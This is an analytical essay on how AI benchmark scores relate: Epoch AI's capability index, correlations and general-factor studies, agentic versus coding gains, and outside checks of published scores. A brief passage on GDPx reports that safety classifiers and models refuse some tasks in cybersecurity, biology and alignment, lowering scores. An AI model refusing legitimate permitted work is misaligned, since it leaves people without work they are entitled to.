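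σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.966) ≈ 0.72

or 72%. On WeirdML the same calculation gives 59%. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. The steeper test is better at separating models of similar strength, but only for a short while before it saturates.

Ho and colleagues work backwards from the scores, using a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. This method can compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks. The idea comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams.

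The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 160 has meaning only in comparison with other models' scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* questions this kind of claim, because benchmark scores have regular intervals and a true zero, but the abilities behind them may have neither. It seems safest to treat the index as a good way to rank models and only a rough guide to the distance between them.

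### How well one number fits

The original analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs with consistent setups, and others came from outside sources that used various harnesses. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores and the many agents built specially for SWE-bench Verified.

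The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.86), apparently including scores held back from the fitting. The typical error is about 10 percentage points. That is good for a formula that uses only one piece of information about each model, but the error is larger than most gaps between leading models in a launch table.

The 86% also overstates a little how well the formula predicts differences between models. Some of the variation comes from some tests being much harder than others, and a formula can predict that part without any information about the models. Within a single benchmark, the average R² is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

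Ho and colleagues acknowledge that treating capability as a single number is a simplification, which they chose to see whether the simplest version would work. They got an encouraging result with METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task can be (in human working time) before AI models fail at it too often. Their capability estimates predict the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond and a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. But newer models have both higher capability estimates and longer time horizons, so some agreement was almost guaranteed.

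The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think theirs lean towards maths and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions. A model built for one kind of work may get a low index value even if it is excellent at that work.

Some of the scores come from developers' own reports, which could bias the index if companies publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this by adding its own runs and results from independent leaderboards. (Ho and colleagues' test for selective reporting found no statistically significant sign of it.)

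### Correlations between pairs of tests

A simpler approach is to take two benchmarks at a time and ask whether they put models in the same order. The median rank correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found comes from comparisons of this kind. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. (One paragraph on Epoch AI's page swaps these last two figures, but its summary gives them this way round, and only this way fits its comment that correlations are "nearly as high" across categories.)

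A correlation of 0.73 means that if two models are picked at random, the one that does better on one test will also do better on the other about three times in four, assuming scores are roughly bell-shaped.

The small drop from 0.79 to 0.68 is the more surprising result. It means a maths score predicts a coding score almost as well as it predicts another maths score. But the four categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", so the study doesn't show how closely agentic scores correlate with the others.

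Some of the correlations are also very uncertain, because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included. With five models, even a correlation of 0.9 wouldn't be statistically significant by the usual standard. The median correlation across many such pairs is more reliable than the correlation for any one pair.

### One component with half the variance

Principal component analysis covers all the benchmarks at once. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first principal component is the weighted sum of a model's scores that best reconstructs the whole table when only one number is kept per model. The share of variance it "explains" is the share of the differences between models that it can reproduce. The second component is the weighted sum that most improves the reconstruction while being uncorrelated with the first, and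 so on.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component explains about half the variance in models' scores. That is a large share, because the first component would explain only a little of the variance if dozens of benchmarks were unrelated. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, ranging among the most heavily weighted benchmarks from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The component is close to an ordinary average, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on most benchmarks. A second, much weaker component separates Claude models from the others, hence the name "Claudiness".

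The other half of the variance is a mixture of noise and more specific skills. The method also needs a complete table of scores, so Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models. These estimates tend to follow the patterns already in the data, which can exaggerate the common pattern.

### Why close rivals are harder to rank

Vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate strongly across children aged 5 to 15, mainly because older children know more of both. In a class of ten-year-olds, one score predicts the other much less well. Benchmark scores also correlate more strongly when the AI models being compared range widely in ability. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order.

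Statisticians call this restriction of range. Suppose that scores on one test predict scores on another along a straight line, with some noise around it. If you keep only the strongest models, they differ less along the line, but the noise is as large as before, so it makes up more of the remaining variation. The correlation in the smaller group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation across all models and u is the smaller group's spread (its standard deviation) as a fraction of the full spread. If r is 0.73 and the leading models have 30% of the full spread, then

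r′ = (0.73 × 0.3) / √(1 − 0.533 + 0.048) ≈ 0.31

When scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.31, whichever of two models scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A figure of 30% isn't extreme. Ho and colleagues list estimated capabilities for 17 well-known models, and the spread among the top four is only about a fifth of the spread across the whole list. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.73 would fall to about 0.22 among those four.

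This calculation is only an illustration. The formula is for ordinary correlations between scores, while Epoch AI's 0.73 is a correlation between ranks. The formula also assumes a linear relationship and constant noise, and neither assumption holds when a test is close to saturation. The real correlation among current rivals could be higher or lower than 0.31, but is very likely well below 0.73.

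Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch AI's index for three models released in 2026, with GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. All three scores would fit inside an uncertainty interval as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, which runs from 151.5 to 158.4 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues measured in 2025, Astra's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 would equal six to eight weeks of progress.

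The ranking of models also depends on which benchmarks are counted. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates a model's capability using only the benchmarks from one subject. Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering, but Astra's 170 on maths was a record.

A 2-point lead on the index is a poor guide to which model will score higher on a particular test. Under the index formula, Astra's lead near the middle of the scale should be about 4 percentage points on a test with WeirdML's slope and about 10 on a test with ARC-AGI's. If each model's predicted score has a typical error of 10 points and the errors are independent, Fable 5.1 would still outscore Astra nearly two times in five on a test like WeirdML and almost one time in four on a test like ARC-AGI.

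Other indexes have the same limitation. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science and on the company's tests of robotics and interactive 3D design, while Fable 5.2 leads on physics reasoning and factual knowledge. For someone choosing a model for robotics, the robotics test is a better guide than the index, although the scores there are also close (79 to 75).

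An index also ranks models without showing whether any of them is good enough for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### What the common factor might be

In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single factor, *g*, explains this. Psychologists have argued about the pattern ever since. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies Spearman's analysis to AI models and asks how much of the correlation between their benchmark scores comes only from progress over time.

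Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five tests in the main analysis: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two maths tests and a coding test. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people. Krakauer then fitted a trend line to each benchmark and kept only the amount by which each model beat or missed the score expected for its release date. The first component still accounted for 77%, and every pair of tests was still positively correlated. So general improvement over time explains only part of the pattern.

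These percentages aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's figure of one half. Krakauer's five tests all consist of short, self-contained problems, while Epoch AI's set also includes agentic tasks and video questions, which have less in common with one another. Using five tests also raises the minimum share, because the first component would account for at least 20% of the variation even if the tests were unrelated.

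Model size may also explain why scores rise together, since companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones. Kearns (2025) examined this in an Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (construct validity means that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure). Kearns applied the standard method from psychology to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The method produced a dominant factor that looks like a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model.

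Kearns's alternative treats size as one influence on several separate capabilities, which produce the scores with some measurement error. After adjusting for complexity, it fits the data better than the standard method does, and the dominant factor disappears. It also predicts results on unseen tests more accurately than a computer science approach that compresses the scores into components without allowing for measurement error.

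*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also found a strong link between model size and the general factor, across more than 4,000 models. It used data from the same leaderboard, so the two studies don't independently confirm the link.

I think the general factor is real even though it is linked to model size. If larger models are better at most things, a factor that follows size will still help predict how a model does on a new task. But it will do little to distinguish two flagship models of similar size, and closed developers rarely publish model sizes.

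Even after allowing for models' age and size, scores could rise together for either of two reasons, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but companies work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

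The difference matters most for tasks that no benchmark covers. High scores on maths and coding are good evidence of how well a model would do on an unusual task if the deep explanation is right, but weak evidence if the contingent one is, because the developer may not have trained the model for that task. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation, partly because Claude models were exceptional at agentic coding but not at advanced maths. It suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether the scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model.

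### Has the common factor weakened?

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in the share of variance explained by the first component, which was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 77% among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies starting to specialise, rather than all following the same approach of building ever larger models.

That may be right, but each period has only seven models, and restriction of range could produce the same result. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the maximum score on a test, their scores bunch together and correlations tend to fall, even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

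The paper's most striking figure, a fall to 64% after September 2024, is even weaker evidence because it comes from four models on four tests. Krakauer acknowledges that this sample is too small to confirm a second factor, and the permutation tests on the larger groups found only one factor.

Krakauer also argues that there are trade-offs beneath the general factor, such as knowledge against coding. Removing the first component leaves seven of the ten correlations between tests negative, with an average of −0.24. But most of this negative correlation comes from the removal itself. The first component gives the five tests almost equal weight, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and if one is positive, the others must be negative on balance. That alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25.

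### One factor or several

Hardy and colleagues had much more data, including models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, ranging from a single factor behind all the answers to six unrelated factors. They preferred a structure in which each answer depends on a general factor plus a factor specific to its benchmark, which predicted held-out answers better than the single factor did. Six unrelated factors predicted them about as well, but couldn't explain why scores on different benchmarks rise together.

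They then re-ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for who had submitted each model and how it had been tuned. The new ranking was broadly similar to the leaderboard (a rank correlation of 0.86), and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in that group. A leaderboard can therefore identify strong models without reliably showing which are the strongest.

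The corrected ranking may still be wrong, because some contributors may be better at training models, and adjusting for the contributor could remove part of that real advantage. Many of the 4,000 entries are variants of a few base models, and none are closed flagship models. Hardy and colleagues add that the structure they preferred is known, with human data, to make the general factor look stronger than it is.

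*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces Epoch AI's single number with four: fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). In the paper's model, a benchmark can draw on all four in different proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

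The four-axis version predicts left-out scores much better than a single axis, but some of the improvement probably comes from including human test-takers along with AI models. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and GPQA's science questions nearly impossible, while many models have the opposite pattern, and a single scale can't fit both. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that comparing AI models with each other takes four numbers.

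Estimating extra axes also takes more data than is available. Only 6% of the table of scores by test-taker and benchmark was filled, and at first different runs of the analysis produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers added two assumptions: that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. The newest models' positions on the legacy QA axis depend almost entirely on these assumptions, because no frontier model has taken the tests that define it.

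## Where agentic and tool-use scores part from coding scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, up from 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks, the score rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%. In the same table, Astra gained 1.1 points on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and 20.6 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which OpenAI lists under coding. A reader who saw only the first two results might conclude that Astra had improved at running business software but barely at programming, while a reader who saw only the last two might conclude the opposite.

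### Comparing gains on different tests

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing gains, because a model that already scores 90% has only 10 points left to win. Odds, the number of successes for each failure, work better. Doubling a model's odds takes it from 50% to 67%, but from 90% only to 95%. The formula behind Epoch AI's capability index can be rewritten in terms of odds:

ln( score / (1 − score) ) = α(C − D)

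If a new model's capability C is higher by some amount, the left side rises by α times that amount, whatever the test's difficulty D. Equal improvements in capability can still produce unequal gains if the slope α differs.

The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* attributes the slopes to how much a test's questions vary in difficulty. Scores on a test whose questions are all about equally hard move a lot when models improve near that level and hardly at all otherwise, while a test with questions ranging from easy to very hard has scores that move a little at every level.

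The scores below all come from OpenAI's table for Astra, which also covers two successive Claude models.

| Benchmark | Kind | Sol to Astra | Odds multiplied by | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 18.1% to 41.4% | 3.2 | 17.4% to 31.4% | 2.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 65.7% to 72.6% | 1.4 | – | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 53.6% to 59.3% | 1.3 | – | – |
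| BrowseComp | Web research | 90.4% to 91.5% | 1.1 | – | – |
| Internal database migration | Coding | 42.7% to 63.9% | 2.4 | 50.3% to 57.8% | 1.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 37.3% to 57.9% | 2.3 | 44.5% to 55.8% | 1.6 |
| FrontierCode Main | Coding | 47.5% to 53.3% | 1.3 | 53.5% to 50.9% | 0.9 |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 72.7% to 74.1% | 1.1 | 69.9% to 67.4% | 0.9 |

Astra's gains vary far more within each group than between the groups. The average multiplier (a geometric mean) is about 1.6 for the first four tests and 1.7 for the coding tests, so this release shows no general gap between agentic work and coding. These averages are rough because OpenAI chose the tests, and because OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit, so its scores convert only loosely to odds. Without the migration test, which OpenAI built, the coding average drops to about 1.5.

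Claude Fable 5.1 comes closer to a real split between agentic and coding scores. Its odds of success on AutomationBench roughly doubled, while its FrontierCode and DeepSWE scores each fell by about 2.5 points. However, part of the AutomationBench gain comes from a change in how Anthropic handled refusals, the two declines are small enough to be due to chance, and the model's scores on the other two coding tests rose.

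OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores followed a similar pattern, rising most on AutomationBench, less on Terminal-Bench and the migration test, and hardly at all on FrontierCode and DeepSWE. The companies may have trained their models on similar tasks, but the design of the tests could also produce this pattern.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduces a harder version of that test, suggests that one difference is how much the prompts specify. It quotes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that asks for a faster replacement for part of a Python library. The prompt lists the features the model can ignore, describes the hidden checks and states how much faster the new code must be. FrontierCode prompts specify less. A prompt may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists in a parallel piece of code, and a model that fixes only the first loses marks.

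If this difference explains the pattern, the split is between tasks that state their goal in full and tasks with unstated expectations, and both groups include coding benchmarks. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial reason to stress the value of working out what users want. Still, DeepSWE seems to fit this explanation, since Anthropic complained that the benchmark's hidden tests reject solutions based on reasonable readings of ambiguous tasks.

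The marking rule also affects the size of a gain. When Artificial Analysis ran AutomationBench with credit for each objective, Sol scored 60% and Astra 69%, a rise of 9 points instead of 23. Strict marking magnifies improvements because a model must meet every objective to complete a task. Suppose a task has three independent objectives. A model that meets each one 60% of the time completes the whole task 22% of the time, and a model that meets each one 69% of the time completes it 33% of the time. A 15% increase in the success rate per objective therefore produces an increase of about 50% in the rate for whole tasks.

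### GPT-6.2 and the GDPx benchmark

The gap is wider in OpenAI's next generation. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on its general Intelligence Index but no higher on its Coding Agent Index. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the general index and lost 3 on the coding one.

GPT-6.2 Sol's coding index fell by 3 points, but the model probably didn't get worse at writing code. Artificial Analysis traces the drop to SWE-Atlas-QnA, on which the model scored 14 points lower because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. In September the coding index matched a plain average of that test, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE. If the three tests are still weighted equally, a 14-point loss on one would lower the index by almost 5 points. The index fell by only 3, so the model must have gained about 5 points in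 total on the other two.

GPT-6.2 Astra's flat coding score is harder to explain away, because Astra's score on GDPx, a broad agentic benchmark, doubled over the same interval. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced the benchmark in *GDPx* for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that publishes a paid newsletter. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields where the firm expects the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, law, trading and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6% on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard in early November. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, but described it as "bad at SWE" (software engineering).

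The launch results already showed a similar profile. GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and, by a wide margin, in recursive self-improvement, which covers work on improving AI systems. Gemini 4 Carbon led narrowly in software engineering and also led in biology. Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, and had the highest total score, 12.0%. Almost every model scored zero in finance and law, so those two fields didn't help distinguish the models.

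However, the result for each field is based on only about 19 tasks (206 tasks across 11 fields), and a score of 20% on that many tasks has a standard error of 9 points. Even the overall lead of 2.9 points over Fable 5.2 could be due to chance if each model attempted each task once. Whether a score is bad also depends on how other models did. GPT-6 Astra had tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's coding index in September, so a model that matches it can still be a very good programmer.

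Some models come with safety classifiers, separate systems that block requests in sensitive areas. These can lower a model's total score, because a blocked task scores zero, just like a failed one. Kan and colleagues say the classifiers sometimes intervene in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. If all 11 fields had equal weight and a model refused every task in those three, a total of 19.3% would mean an average of about 27% in the other eight. The true effect is smaller, because the classifiers block only some tasks.

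SemiAnalysis also publishes a second leaderboard that leaves out those three fields. It also switches finance and law to partial credit there, so comparing the two rankings doesn't isolate the effect of refusals. The first ranking is more useful to a biologist whose requests get blocked, and the second to someone who designs chips.

Refusals may also explain some of the doubling. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra's classifiers were weaker than its predecessor's, although the new model itself refused some tasks that the old classifiers would have blocked.

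SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the benchmark, which it uses to promote its newsletter. It built the tasks with 14 specialist data companies, which stand to benefit if developers decide their models need more practice in these fields. This gives SemiAnalysis no obvious reason to favour one developer, but it does give the firm a reason to present its test as more realistic than others. Kan and colleagues do so, dismissing favourable opinions of Gemini 4 Neon on Twitter as a reaction to how pleasant the model is to work with.

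### Models with lopsided results

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did very well on one agentic test and much worse on two coding tests run by an outside company, Cognition. Its published BrowseComp score of 91.2% is within half a point of Astra's. But among the eight models Cognition tested, it came seventh on FrontierCode 1.1 and last on FrontierCode 2.0, where it scored 17.7% and Astra scored 42.8%. Some of the contrast must come from difficulty, because the leading models all score around 90% on BrowseComp, which leaves little room for any of them to score much higher than the others.

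Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 62% on Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench, above GPT-5.6 Sol and 7 points below Astra. On GDPx it scored 2.7%, the lowest of the 13 models in SemiAnalysis's comparison, while Astra scored 9.6%. Both tests are agentic, and a ceiling can't explain these results, so skill with business software evidently doesn't guarantee skill at specialised professional work.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has a different imbalance in OpenAI's table. It comes second of six on DeepSWE with 73.8% but last on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 19.1%, about half the next lowest score. A buyer who had seen only the DeepSWE score would badly misjudge how the model does in a terminal. The table has no scores for it on AutomationBench, OSWorld 2.0 or BrowseComp, so it doesn't show whether the weakness extends to agentic work outside coding.

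### Claude's profile over several years

Epoch AI's analysis of "Claudiness" shows that Claude models have had a recognisable profile of scores for years, which makes it less likely to be chance than an odd profile in a single release. The largest pattern in Epoch's table of scores is general capability. The second largest gives positive weight to four agentic tests: The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSUniverse and OSWorld (computer use), and a test based on the factory-building game Factorio. It gives negative weight to two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that score highest on this second pattern are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

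A model can score high on the component by being unusually good at agentic tasks or unusually bad at vision and maths, relative to its general level. GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini are both in the bottom five, so a low score doesn't mean a model is weak overall.

The component is only borderline significant, since it barely stood out when Epoch AI compared its size with the largest patterns in random data of the same shape. The estimates that filled gaps in the table could also have strengthened or weakened it. But the component matches Anthropic's known priorities, which makes it a bit more believable than the statistics alone would.

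SWE-bench Verified isn't among the seven tests with the largest weights. So the component mainly contrasts computer use and office work with vision and maths, and coding falls somewhere in between, even though Claude models are known for coding.

The four-axis version of Epoch AI's index also groups coding with agentic work. It has no separate coding axis, and SWE-bench Pro, a hard coding test, is one of the three benchmarks that align most closely with its agentic axis. Another is the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects. The agentic axis is less stable than the others, since four of the ten runs of the analysis placed 18 older or smaller models differently on it.

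Claude's strength in coding is clearer in other data. When Ho and colleagues used their one-number formula to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence of specialisation, which seems right. A good harness could also raise a model's score above the prediction.

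They also found that SWE-bench Verified scores were a very poor predictor of METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can handle. For models held back from the fitting, the predictions were worse than guessing the average. The number of models was small, but the result is a reason not to read a coding score as a measure of how well a model sustains long work in general.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses domain-specific versions of the index to compare each Claude model's software engineering and maths scores with its general level. Most generations scored above their general level in software engineering, and recent ones still do. Claude's weakness in maths may be fading, because Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general level in that domain. By the same measure, GPT-6 Astra is 4 points above its general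 level in maths and 2 below it in software engineering, according to Lee's figures.

Epoch AI scales each of these domain indexes to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so readers can't use them to judge whether coding is improving faster than maths across the industry. Only differences between models, or a sudden jump by one model, are informative. A domain index may also use as few as two benchmarks.

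### One general ability or many separate ones

If Epoch AI's "deep" account is right and one ability underlies all the scores, progress should be fairly even across benchmarks, and any unevenness would come from the tests or from chance. If the "contingent" account is right and there are many separate abilities, models' score profiles should be uneven wherever companies have different priorities.

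Past AI systems include both narrow and general ones. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they outperformed systems built specially for particular language tasks.

Claude's long-standing profile is slight evidence for the contingent account, but Epoch AI thinks companies' spending may be stronger evidence. Developers are spending heavily on specialised training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises and gets rewarded for success. They would have less reason to buy one for each industry if general improvement made models better at the work in all of them. The argument isn't conclusive, because practice in one simulated workplace might also help in others.

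The OpenAI results are mixed on this point. GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its GDPx score without any gain on the coding index, which is hard to explain with a simple version of the deep account. But GPT-6 Astra improved at least slightly on all eight tests in the table above, including in areas as different as web research and database migration. A company as large as OpenAI can work on all of these at once, so even broad progress is compatible with the contingent account. If that account is right, though, Epoch AI expects that companies would have to pay for each improvement separately.

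### Why profiles become uneven

Targeted training is the most natural explanation for Astra's jump on AutomationBench. OpenAI says it gave the model "targeted training for professional environments", and AutomationBench simulates one. But Astra didn't gain on every test of professional work. Artificial Analysis found that it improved by about 90 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks, but fell behind Sol on the firm's version of GDPval.

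The GDPval result may have more to do with working habits than with ability. Astra took an average of 24 turns per task, while Sol took 45 and Fable 5.1 took 60. OpenAI says it trained Astra to include only the context that matters in its work, and graders may have wanted more. On AA-Briefcase, Astra's analysis improved but its presentation got worse. GPT-6.2 Sol's omissions on SWE-Atlas-QnA look like a related problem. Fable 5.1 has the opposite problem on FrontierCode, where it loses marks for changing more than the task requires. In all these cases, how much the model tends to do affects its score, and a user could probably correct some of this with an instruction.

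Harness fit is a weaker explanation for Astra's gains, at least on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis ran that test both for its Intelligence Index and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Astra beat Sol by 59% to 40% in the first setup and by 56% to 37% in the second. OpenAI reported a gap of 20.6 points. Because the gap is about 20 points in all three sets of results, it probably reflects the model rather than the harness.

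Tool formats are harder to rule out. A model learns to call tools in a particular format during training, and an unfamiliar one can cause errors unrelated to the task. In earlier experiments on web tasks, Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI's models with another. This effect could distort comparisons between companies, and it might partly explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's poor result in the terminal. It is less likely to distort a comparison between two successive models from one company, unless the company changed the format between them.

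Some of the apparent stagnation in coding comes from tests that don't separate models well. DeepSWE may be effectively saturated below 100%, since Sol, Astra, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all score between 72.7% and 74.1% on it in OpenAI's table, although they range from 19.1% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench. If some hidden tests reject valid solutions, the highest achievable score could be well below 100%. Artificial Analysis measured a decline on DeepSWE from 72% for Sol to 68% for Astra, but the standard error of that difference is about 6 points if each model ran once.

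Scores can bunch together without any ceiling at all, as Cognition's two versions of FrontierCode show.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
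| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |

The eight models' scores span 11 points on the old version and 28 on the new one. The new tasks involve larger code changes and have 43% more "blocking" requirements. If a model misses any one of these, the score is reduced to zero.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 47.5% on the old version. If Sol also scored about the same as Argon on the new version, Astra's improvement over Sol would be 16.5 points instead of 5.8. That guess about Sol may be wrong, since SWE-2's steep drop shows that models with similar scores on one version can differ on the other. But because the gain could be much larger on the new version, a small gain on FrontierCode 1.1 is poor evidence that Astra's coding had stalled.

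## What outside evaluators find when they test the models themselves

Most of the scores discussed so far come from tests that developers ran themselves. Outside evaluators can rerun those tests to see whether they get similar scores, or run other tests to see whether the results a developer chose to present represent the model fairly.

### Repeating a published test

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science test, with scores from its own runs. It covered eight developers, using the best model it had already tested from each.

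| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
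| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the eight differences is statistically significant. Even Llama 4 Maverick's published score is only one standard error above Epoch AI's.

Still, six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA result, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Without that figure, six of the seven scores that labs reported themselves are higher, which would happen about 6% of the time if higher and lower scores were equally likely. The seven scores are 1.1 points higher on average, a difference too small to matter much even if it isn't due to chance.

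The check could also miss much more than that. Epoch AI counts a difference as significant when it exceeds about two standard errors, so Grok 4's published score could have been almost 4 points too high, and Claude Opus 4.1's about 6, and both would still have passed. If a developer gained 3 points by reporting the best of several runs, and the standard error was 2.6 points, the check would flag that model only about one time in five. Comparing the developer's run with Epoch AI's question by question would be more sensitive, but the developer would have to publish the model's individual answers.

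Some discrepancies are large. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but can't say which ones because developers often don't report their prompts. The model isn't among the eight above because Anthropic had a better one by then.

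GPQA Diamond is also one of the easier tests to repeat. Epoch AI scored o3 about 15 percentage points lower on FrontierMath than OpenAI did, but the two evaluations used different amounts of computation and different versions of the model.

### Comparing reported and unreported benchmarks

Ho and colleagues looked for selective reporting, which repeat runs can't reveal. They used the formula behind Epoch AI's capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. With it, they estimated each model's capability once from benchmarks that AI labs report and once from benchmarks they don't. If labs train for the tests they advertise, or publish only flattering results, models should look more capable on the reported tests.

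The unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder than the reported ones, so Ho and colleagues kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later. They then compared nine reported benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, with ten unreported ones.

Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. That is about 2.6 months of progress at the paper's estimated rate of 0.55 units a year (the paper gives a sixth of a year), and nearly as large as the paper's estimated 0.14-unit gap between o3 and GPT-5.

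To see whether chance could explain the difference, they split the benchmarks into random groups many times and compared the results. The average p-value was 0.22, so random splits produced a difference this large about a fifth of the time. The result isn't statistically significant, but with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect of two or three months.

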